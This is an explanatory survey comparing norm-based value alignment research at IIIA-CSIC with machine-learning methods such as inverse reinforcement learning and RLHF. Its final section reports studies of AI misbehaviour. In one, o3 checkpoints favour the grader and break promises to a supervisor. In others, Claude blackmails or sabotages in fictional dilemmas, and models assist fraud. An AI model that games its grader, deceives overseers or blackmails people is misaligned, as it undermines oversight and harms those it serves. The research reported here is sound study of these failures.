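# Value alignment through norms: the IIIA-CSIC approach compared with machine-learning alignment

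## The value alignment problem and how machine learning approaches it

Value alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in accordance with human values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that researchers should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. This is one of the best-known formulations of the problem. The danger he described is that a capable system will pursue the objective its designers wrote down, even when that objective leaves out variables that people care about. Optimising such an objective will often push the omitted variables to extreme values.

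Machine-learning researchers mostly try to infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback, and train a system on the result. A smaller European community defines what a value such as equality means in a given setting, then looks for the norms, or rules, that best promote it. Its centre is IIIA-CSIC, the AI institute of the Spanish National Research Council, near Barcelona, and it has allies at the University of Barcelona, Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, Delft, Bath and Goldsmiths in London. Many of these researchers come from the study of multi-agent systems, in which several agents, software or human, act and affect one another. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) describes the related European project VALAWAI, which aims to build "value-aware" systems that represent the relevant values and norms and can use them to justify decisions.

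Russell is a common point of reference. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), from the Madrid group, cites him for the requirement of alignment and for the principles a solution should follow.

### Agents, rewards and policies

Machine-learning work on alignment uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. An agent is anything that observes its situation and acts, such as a program driving a car. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the colour of the traffic light. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking. A reward function assigns a number to each step based on the state, the action and what happens next. A policy specifies the agent's behaviour as the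 probability of each action in every state.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. This model adds a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. The return of a course of action is the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

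In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward function, and small oversights can ruin it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner. If the designer rewards the act of cleaning up dirt, the optimal policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

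Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell developed the method in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's 2018 explainer, *Learning from humans*, uses driving to show why it is useful. To write a driver's reward function by hand, a programmer would have to list everything that matters on the road and assign each item a weight, including exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. IRL estimates these weights from recordings of people driving.

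The simplest version assumes a finite set of states and an observer who knows the person's whole policy. The observer first supposes that this policy is optimal for some reward function that only the person knows. That supposition becomes a set of inequalities. Label the actions so that the person takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ the table for some other action a, R the list of rewards for the states, and I the identity matrix. Ng and Russell proved that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a:

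(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the person collects by continuing to take action 1 from there. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ compares the values of the states that action 1 and action a lead to. The inequality therefore holds when no departure from the observed behaviour would have yielded more reward.

The algorithm must choose among all the lists R that satisfy the inequalities. Ng and Russell favoured rewards that leave a wide gap between the best action and the next best. They also penalised large rewards, so that only a few states have a reward. Both criteria fit into linear programming, a standard technique that computers handle efficiently. For larger problems, where the observer has only samples of behaviour, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed, and searched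 for the weights.

The problem is ill-posed because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so any method must choose among them. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, satisfies the inequalities whatever the person does. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" and proposed two criteria for choosing a reward function despite it.

Excluding the all-zero reward does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among a, b and c and always picks a. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a case of this kind in a proof. The agent's behaviour is optimal under any reward function that places no option above a. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for a, b and c fit it, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9. This does no harm while a is available. Once a runs out, the first set of rewards favours b and the second favours c, and more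 observations of the agent picking a would not show which set is right. Skalse and Abate reached a parallel conclusion for the models of behaviour that IRL researchers normally use. The ambiguity causes no trouble as long as the system applies the learnt reward in the environment where it learnt it, but it may cause trouble in a new one.

People's mistakes make their rewards easier to infer. Many IRL methods assume that people are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), so they pick better options more often but still sometimes pick worse ones. The number β measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose a person picks a 60 times in 100, b 30 times and c 10 times. If β is 1, the reward of b exceeds that of c by ln(30/10), or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed an estimator that infers rewards from observed frequencies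 in this way. They proved bounds on its error that hold even while the person is still learning what they like, provided the person's own estimates converge on the truth. If people learn to pick the best option but their mistakes need not follow this pattern, an observer can identify the favourite but, in general, nothing more.

The reward that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers depends on its model of human error. Skalse and Abate found that even a mildly wrong assumption about the discount rate, or about which outcomes follow from which actions, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who does not know how rational the person is. Someone who keeps choosing an option may want it and plan well, or may want to avoid it but consistently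 choose against their own wishes, and the observer would see the same behaviour. They proved that no observer can split a policy uniquely into a reward function and a way of planning, and that a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right split. They concluded that the observer also needs some simple normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. IRL therefore still relies on human judgements about what is good, though it needs fewer of them than a hand-written reward function does, and they are easier to overlook.

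### A machine that is unsure of the objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, found two flaws in using plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for alignment. First, the machine might adopt the human's reward as its own, so a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the objective of maximizing the human's reward. Second, IRL assumes that the human simply acts well while the robot watches, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher points out where the spare beans are and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

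Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward function contains a parameter θ representing what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and updates it as it watches the human act. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, so the designer need not program either as a separate goal.

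In the worked example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who acts as an expert takes the best immediate reward by making two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the immediate reward falls by 0.02 to 1.00, but a robot that expects the human to teach takes this as a sign of near-indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

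Acting well therefore differs from showing what one wants, and a system that treats every action as an expert demonstration will misread people who are trying to teach it. The same group tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward function than expert demonstrations did, on every measure. The "human" in those trials was itself an algorithm, so the experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well real people would teach the robot.

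Russell built a general programme on this idea. Slides from a January 2017 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), set out three principles: the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argued that uncertainty about the true objective makes a machine more controllable and more deferential. The Madrid group's summary, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, differs significantly on the second principle, because it requires machines to know how the preferences are defined, whereas Russell has them start out uncertain.

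### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks cannot be taught by demonstration because no human can perform them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of robots with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. Nobody can steer such a robot through a backflip by hand, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Their method asks people only for that judgement. They described it as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the human can only state preferences. Researchers now call this family of methods reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

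Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward. In the second, the software selects pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person marks one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. In the third, a neural network called the reward model fits a reward function to all the judgements so far and supplies the predicted rewards to the agent.

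The link between judgements and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(x) is the total predicted reward of clip x, then:

P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(y)]))

A reward gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or a 73% chance that the person prefers x. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

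The algorithm fits the reward model by assigning each comparison a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose x and 1.31 if the person chose y. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted probability of x from 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

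The method needed little human time. Agents learnt simulated robotics tasks and Atari games without access to the true reward. Non-experts spent between half an hour and five hours giving feedback, and judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues could not see how to write a reward function for the backflip by hand, but an agent learnt it from about an hour of feedback.

OpenAI then applied RLHF to a general-purpose language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3, which had learnt to predict the next word of internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.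 The team used rankings for some 33,000 prompts to fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored highly on the reward model.

In that last stage, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model drifted from the version that imitated the contractors. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. It is used because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy optimized too strongly for that estimate ends up exploiting the estimate's errors.

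Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself. But the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and a single reward function has to combine their differing preferences into one score. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had mostly learnt the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

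*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, describes human feedback and supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers, as still the main alignment techniques for single language models. Laboratories also use written principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, which dates from 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of principles. A model then takes over part of the contractors' work by judging which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements help to train the reward model. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. These texts consist of ordinary sentences that a model must interpret case by case, whereas IIIA-CSIC researchers define a value more strictly, as a formula that scores states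 of the world.

### The case for learning values

People who favour learning think that any explicit list of values will be incomplete, and that the gaps become dangerous in capable systems. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, holds that we may not be able to articulate our values and needs, so we must design technologies that "respond to human values and needs, whatever they are". On this view, a better specification postpones the problem, because designers cannot list values they have not thought of. A machine that is designed to treat its model of human values as incomplete has a reason to keep learning.

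Learning from comparisons is also practical, because people can recognise better behaviour more easily than they can define it, and doing so takes no expertise in ethics or programming. Zeng and colleagues prefer to start from stated principles, but they grant that learning from human data removes the need to specify ethical rules in advance. They object that it also absorbs the biases of the data and may lack moral robustness.

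The machine-learning approach can also generalize beyond its training data. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on data that was more than 96% English, yet it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred its answers at about the same rate as those who had. Nobody had to work out in advance what a good answer would be in each of these settings. The evidence is strongest for following instructions and weaker for moral values. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

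A trained reward model gives each answer a single number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues in Madrid criticize such rewards because they are generally not tied to any named value. A user therefore cannot tell from the score whether the system gave up some fairness to be more helpful.

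## IIIA-CSIC's approach: define values explicitly and choose norms that promote them

Researchers at IIIA-CSIC treat alignment as a property of norms, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly treat it as a property of a trained system. In this approach, a norm is a rule set by a designer or authority that permits, requires or forbids actions, or changes their outcomes.

### Scoring a norm by the changes it brings

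Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) set out the basic model in *Value alignment*, after first presenting it at a workshop in 2019. The model describes the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. A value is a preference between states. For a given person and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the person prefers s′ to s. For example, someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state in which both earn the same pay.

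A norm changes the state that an action leads to. For example, receiving a salary raises a worker's money by the full amount in a world without taxes, but by a fifth less under a 20% income tax.

To measure how well a norm n aligns with a value v, a computer applies the norm and simulates x random paths through the world, each l steps long. It then averages the preference over all the steps:

Algn(n, v) = [sum, over all paths and steps, of Prf(state before the step, state after it)] / (x × l)

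A positive result means that, under the norm, the world tends to improve with respect to that value. The formula treats every step as equally likely, which Sierra and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic because people do not choose their actions at random.

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player nothing. The state consists of the players' running totals, x and y. The three candidate norms are no tax, a fixed tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. On the most direct reading of equality, the preference is the relative gap between the players before the step minus the gap after it:

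Prf(s, s′) = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)

Suppose both players cooperate in the first game, and in the second one cooperates and the other defects.

| Norm | Totals after game 1 | Totals after game 2 | Change in equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 and 6 | 6 and 15 | 0 − 9/15 = −0.60 |
| One-third tax | 4 and 4 | 4 and 10 | 0 − 6/10 = −0.60 |
| Incremental tax | 3 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 0 − 4/7 = −0.57 |

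The one-third tax makes no difference because it shrinks both totals by the same proportion. The incremental tax does slightly better because it takes a larger share of the biggest gain. This ranking matches the one Sierra and colleagues obtained from 20,000 simulated paths of ten games each. Whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, the incremental tax came first and the other two norms tied. When both players chose at random, all three tied.

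Sierra and colleagues also define "equality" in three other ways, and the ranking of the norms depends on which definition is used. Two of these definitions combine equality with the player's own gain. Under them, the norms usually tie, and the incremental tax wins only when the opponent always defects. The last definition counts only the player's own gain, so it is hard to see why it is called equality. Under it, a player who always cooperates ranks no tax first and the incremental tax last.

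### Searching for the best tax rules

Sierra and colleagues compared three norms they had written themselves. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, used a computer to search for the best norms. They replaced the preference between two states with a value semantics function, which scores a single state from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). A normative system is a set of norms in force together, and its alignment is the average score of the final states that simulations reach under it.

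Their test case is a society of 200 simulated agents, whose starting wealth is random, between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who try to skip their taxes in every round. Four norms govern the society:

- Tax rates fix the fraction of their wealth that members of each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest, pay into a common fund.
- Redistribution fixes the share of the fund that goes back to each fifth, after the fund has grown by 5%.
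- Detection fixes the chance of catching an evader in each round, up to a maximum of 50%.
- The fine fixes what a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Montes and Sierra defined equality as 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. They defined fairness as the punishment of evaders, calculated as 2 × the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, minus 1. They combined the two values by multiplying the scores, and made the result negative if both scores were negative.

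The search used a genetic algorithm that started with 100 random settings of the four norms and ran 500 ten-round simulations of each. It then combined high-scoring settings to produce new ones and carried the five best unchanged into the next generation.

The best norms for equality scored 0.95, which corresponds to a Gini index of about 0.03, down from 0.33 at the start. The best norms for fairness scored 0.93, with about 96% of evaders in the poorest fifth. The best norms for both values together scored 0.66.

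Under the best norms for equality, most evaders ended up among the richest people. Everyone else paid between 20% and 35% of their wealth each round, while an evader who escaped detection paid nothing. These norms scored −0.28 for fairness, which means that about 36% of evaders finished in the poorest fifth. The starting score was worse, at −0.59. The fairness formula counts only the evaders in the poorest fifth, so the score is the same whether the rest are rich or in the middle.

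Unexpectedly, the best norms for fairness set a lower fine (56%) than the best norms for equality (61%). The fairness norms instead worked by taking about 70% from the two richest fifths, where undetected evaders gather, and sending much of the money to the middle. Almost nothing flowed into or out of the poorest fifth, so evaders who had fallen there stayed there. Many honest agents also became poorer.

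The norms for the combined goal scored 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness. Montes and Sierra also searched for the norms that maximize the lower of the two scores, and reached 0.74 for both. This compromise had the highest fine of all, 85%, and split the society into a richer and a poorer group, with all the evaders in the poorer one.

### How much each norm contributes

The numbers that such a search returns are hard to interpret, so Montes and Sierra also measured what each norm contributes. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The difficulty is that norms depend on one another. A fine, for example, achieves nothing unless someone catches the evaders. The Shapley value therefore averages a norm's contribution over every order in which the norms could come into force:

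φ(n) = average over all orders of [Algn(earlier norms and n) − Algn(earlier norms alone)]

Four norms can be ordered in 24 ways. To take a norm away, Montes and Sierra set it to a baseline: no taxes, equal shares of the fund, no detection or no fine. With all four norms at the baseline, nobody's wealth changes. They proved that the Shapley values add up to the improvement over this baseline, which for equality is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61.

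| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Improvement over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Tax rates account for about four fifths of the gain in equality. For fairness, redistribution matters as much as detection and fines, although only detection and fines target evaders specifically. The published shares in the last column add up to 0.83 instead of 0.88, a larger gap than rounding could produce.

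Tax rates may affect alignment even though their value in that column is zero. They may raise it alongside some norms and lower it alongside others, so that the effects average to zero. Montes and Sierra proved that a zero means "no effect" only if adding a norm never lowers the alignment, and the norms for the combined goal don't meet that condition.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Montes and Sierra's method credits a norm with promoting a value only after a simulation has shown where the norm leads. A group from IIIA-CSIC, the University of Barcelona and several other universities connects norms to values through actions instead. In the method of Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, each value comes with two scores for every action, both from −1 to 1. One is for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, the other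 for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between them:

promotion = (score for performing − score for skipping) / 2

A prohibition has the same number as the obligation, with the opposite sign. A permission has a fraction of the obligation's number, and the designer chooses the fraction.

The worked example concerns people who come across garbage in their way. Civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. For civility, cleaning up the garbage scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, so a duty to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the duty promotes timeliness by −0.5. Its weighted total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. A duty to clean up all the garbage in sight has a total of 0, because it takes more time, and permission to kick the garbage aside has a total of −1. These norms either contradict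 or duplicate one another, so the method selects only the best one, the duty to clean up what is in the way. In larger problems, standard optimisation software finds the best set of compatible norms.

The two approaches can disagree about the same rule. If evading tax is blameworthy, a ban on it promotes fairness in Serramia and colleagues' method even if the evaders stay rich, whereas by Montes and Sierra's definition it does so only if the evaders end up poor. The action-based method needs no simulation, but somebody has to supply the judgments of actions. Montes and Sierra made a similar complaint about the group's earlier work, which took each norm's support for each value as given. The 2023 version derives that support from the judgments of actions.

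Serramia and colleagues took their judgments from the 2017 European Values Study, a large opinion survey. They used two values, religion and permissiveness, to assess whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. The method recommended permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. For adoption, permission scored 0.56 in Sweden, −0.62 in Albania and just 0.07 in the Czech Republic.

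This is a weak test of the method. Each value's weight is the share of respondents in one group, religious or non-religious, and each judgment is that group's average answer. Multiplying each weight by its judgment and adding the results gives roughly the average answer of the whole population. The method therefore recommended what the average respondent favoured, and the two values served mainly as labels for the groups.

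Adding up scores also means that several norms that each do a little for minor values can outscore one norm that does a lot for the most important value. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call this problem "mediocre norms". They therefore prefer a method without numbers, which ranks norms by the importance of the values they promote and then ranks sets of norms by the norms they contain. They also say that their numerical method is not strictly consequentialist, since it does not weigh the outcomes of actions, but the 2023 paper lists being "inherently utilitarian" among the method's limitations. Both descriptions are partly right, because the method judges actions rather than outcomes but adds up scores as a utilitarian would.

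### Giving one value several meanings

All these methods need someone to define each value, and definitions can differ between groups. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose recording the definitions in a value taxonomy. This is a diagram with a general concept such as fairness at the top, more specific concepts below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Giving values such measurable meanings is called grounding. Each item also has a number for its importance, which can differ between communities.

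Their example is uHelp, an app developed at IIIA-CSIC for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. For a group of single parents, fairness meant that nobody should ask for more help than they volunteer. That rule did not suit a community of volunteers supporting older people, because the older people mostly ask for help and seldom offer it. For this community, fairness meant spreading the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy has a branch for each meaning of fairness. In the second community, the properties for balanced give and take have an importance of 0, and the property for an even workload has an importance of 0.9.

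Osman and d'Inverno score a community's behaviour by multiplying the importance of each property by how far the community satisfies it, then averaging the products. Suppose give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while an even workload has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The community's alignment with fairness is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. A property can also be about an action itself, for example that lying is never acceptable, so the taxonomy can represent both outcome-based and action-based views.

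In a longer account, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), Osman and d'Inverno give reasons for not starting from a universal list of values. The firefighters they worked with in Catalonia had very different values from the firefighters in Costa Rica. At Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, doctors started from the four standard principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and justice. In discussion they added others, such as pain control and quality of life.

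The people concerned agree on the concepts, but engineers write the properties and can get them wrong. For example, Osman and d'Inverno's formula for give and take requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1. People who ask for more help than they offer would satisfy this formula, which is the opposite of the rule Osman and d'Inverno state in words.

### The case for setting rules and writing values down

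The best argument for working with norms is that a platform's host can set rules for every agent on it, including agents it doesn't control. On many platforms, such as online marketplaces, the software agents belong to different owners. Montes and Sierra point out that building values into an agent's reasoning requires full access to its inner workings, which the host may not have. Training on human feedback has the same limitation, since developers can train only the models they control. In software, the host can often make a norm regimented, meaning that it enforces the norm so fully that agents cannot break it. For example, a marketplace can prevent sales below a certain price by making its system reject them, whatever the agents are trying to achieve.

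The argument for explicit values is that people can read, dispute and correct them. Anyone who reads the uHelp formula can see that its inequality points the wrong way. A critic of the tax experiment can object that its fairness formula ignores evaders who get rich, and propose a better one. In a neural reward model, a mistake of this kind would be spread across many numerical parameters, and nobody could find it by reading them. Explicit values also help explain norms. A host who has calculated Shapley values can tell users that a tax is there for equality and detection mainly for fairness.

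This approach depends on the designer choosing good definitions. Montes and Sierra deliberately give the designer "complete control" over what values mean, and their agents learn nothing about values. The tax experiment shows that a search can find norms that satisfy a definition very well, but it cannot show that the definition captures what people mean by fairness.

### From value alignment to value-aware AI

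The IIIA-CSIC programme has since widened from choosing norms to building what its researchers call value-aware AI. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) defines this as a system that identifies and understands a person's value system (the values the person holds and their relative importance), abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. The work on norms belongs mainly to the task of abiding by the value system. Identifying and understanding that system involves learning what values mean to people, so the designer no longer has to supply every definition.

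The wider programme also aims to help people understand their own decisions. The researchers are working with Hospital del Mar to develop a system that shows doctors how well a possible treatment fits the four principles of medical ethics. A similar project uses simulations to train new firefighters, who often arrive with values that differ from their department's. Another project simulates policies that experts classify as hostile to poor people, and has found that these lead to greater inequality than other policies do. The least advanced part of the programme is explaining behaviour in terms of values. Osman describes this research as underdeveloped and plans to build it on the group's explicit definitions.

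## Where the two approaches disagree, and what the evidence shows

Researchers in the two traditions disagree about who should define a value, whose values a system should follow, and whether to align the rules or the agents. They have also tested their methods at very different scales.

### Who decides what a value means

In the IIIA-CSIC approach, the designer decides what each value means and writes it as a formula. A poor formula leads the search to the wrong norms, as the fairness formula did in the tax experiment, but people can read the formula and correct it.

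Machine-learning systems can go wrong even when the reward is right. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, giving high marks to good behaviour. A model can earn those marks by doing what its developers intended, or by predicting what the grader checks for and supplying that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, observers can't tell from the model's behaviour which strategy it is using. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second strategy "reward-seeking" and present a way to measure it.

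They took four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Finally, both copies wrote code, and the team compared how often they used double quotation marks:

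gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when leadership prefers them)

Here logit(r) is ln[r / (1 − r)], which keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. For rates of 80% and 30%, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please users. The team checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or leadership. The method identified the right party in almost every comparison, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the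 four sets of tasks.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The team then repeated the test with honesty in place of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. When the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learnt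 about the grader.

These models were unfinished, so the result does not show how the released o3 behaves. It also does not show that the problem is specific to reward models fitted to human comparisons. An explicit formula would not remove the problem, because an agent trained to maximise the formula's score could learn to pursue the score itself. Montes and Sierra's experiment could not have revealed this problem because the taxpayers in their simulation do not learn.

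Whether written principles help a learned model is a separate question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the text in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether principles and reasons add anything to examples of good behaviour. It uses fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process.

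| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

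Training on the advice worked with a small fraction of the text, even though the advice looks much less like the test. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit came from that step. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

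Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) better isolated the effect of the written text. They trained models on documents about different specifications, then gave them the same examples of good behaviour. The models adopted different values.

Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to check whether they follow a written principle. In July 2026, two months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Anthropic presented case studies of leading models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

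Lindsey's remark is a team's general judgement, whereas Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments on a few kinds of dilemma. Their findings partly support Lindsey. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved scores on those dilemmas but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide opposing evidence. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each failure already had a public benchmark, so someone had defined it in measurable terms.

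Written values therefore seem to help a learned model, especially when the training explains the reasons for them. This supports IIIA-CSIC's case for writing values down, but not its preference for formulas, because the constitution is written in ordinary prose. A stronger test would combine the two experiments by training a model on written principles and their reasons, then giving it Højmark and colleagues' documents about a grader that rewards broken promises. If the model still kept its promises, that would show it had learned more from the principles than what graders reward.

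### Whose values count

When people disagree, a designer can choose openly how to combine their views. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) propose a method for this in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, one of the publications that the European Commission's research database lists for the VALAWAI project on the page CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*. They describe each person's value system in numbers and use ℓp-regression to find the consensus closest to everyone. For a single number, the method amounts to choosing the x that minimises

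(|x − x₁|ᵖ + |x − x₂|ᵖ + … + |x − xₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

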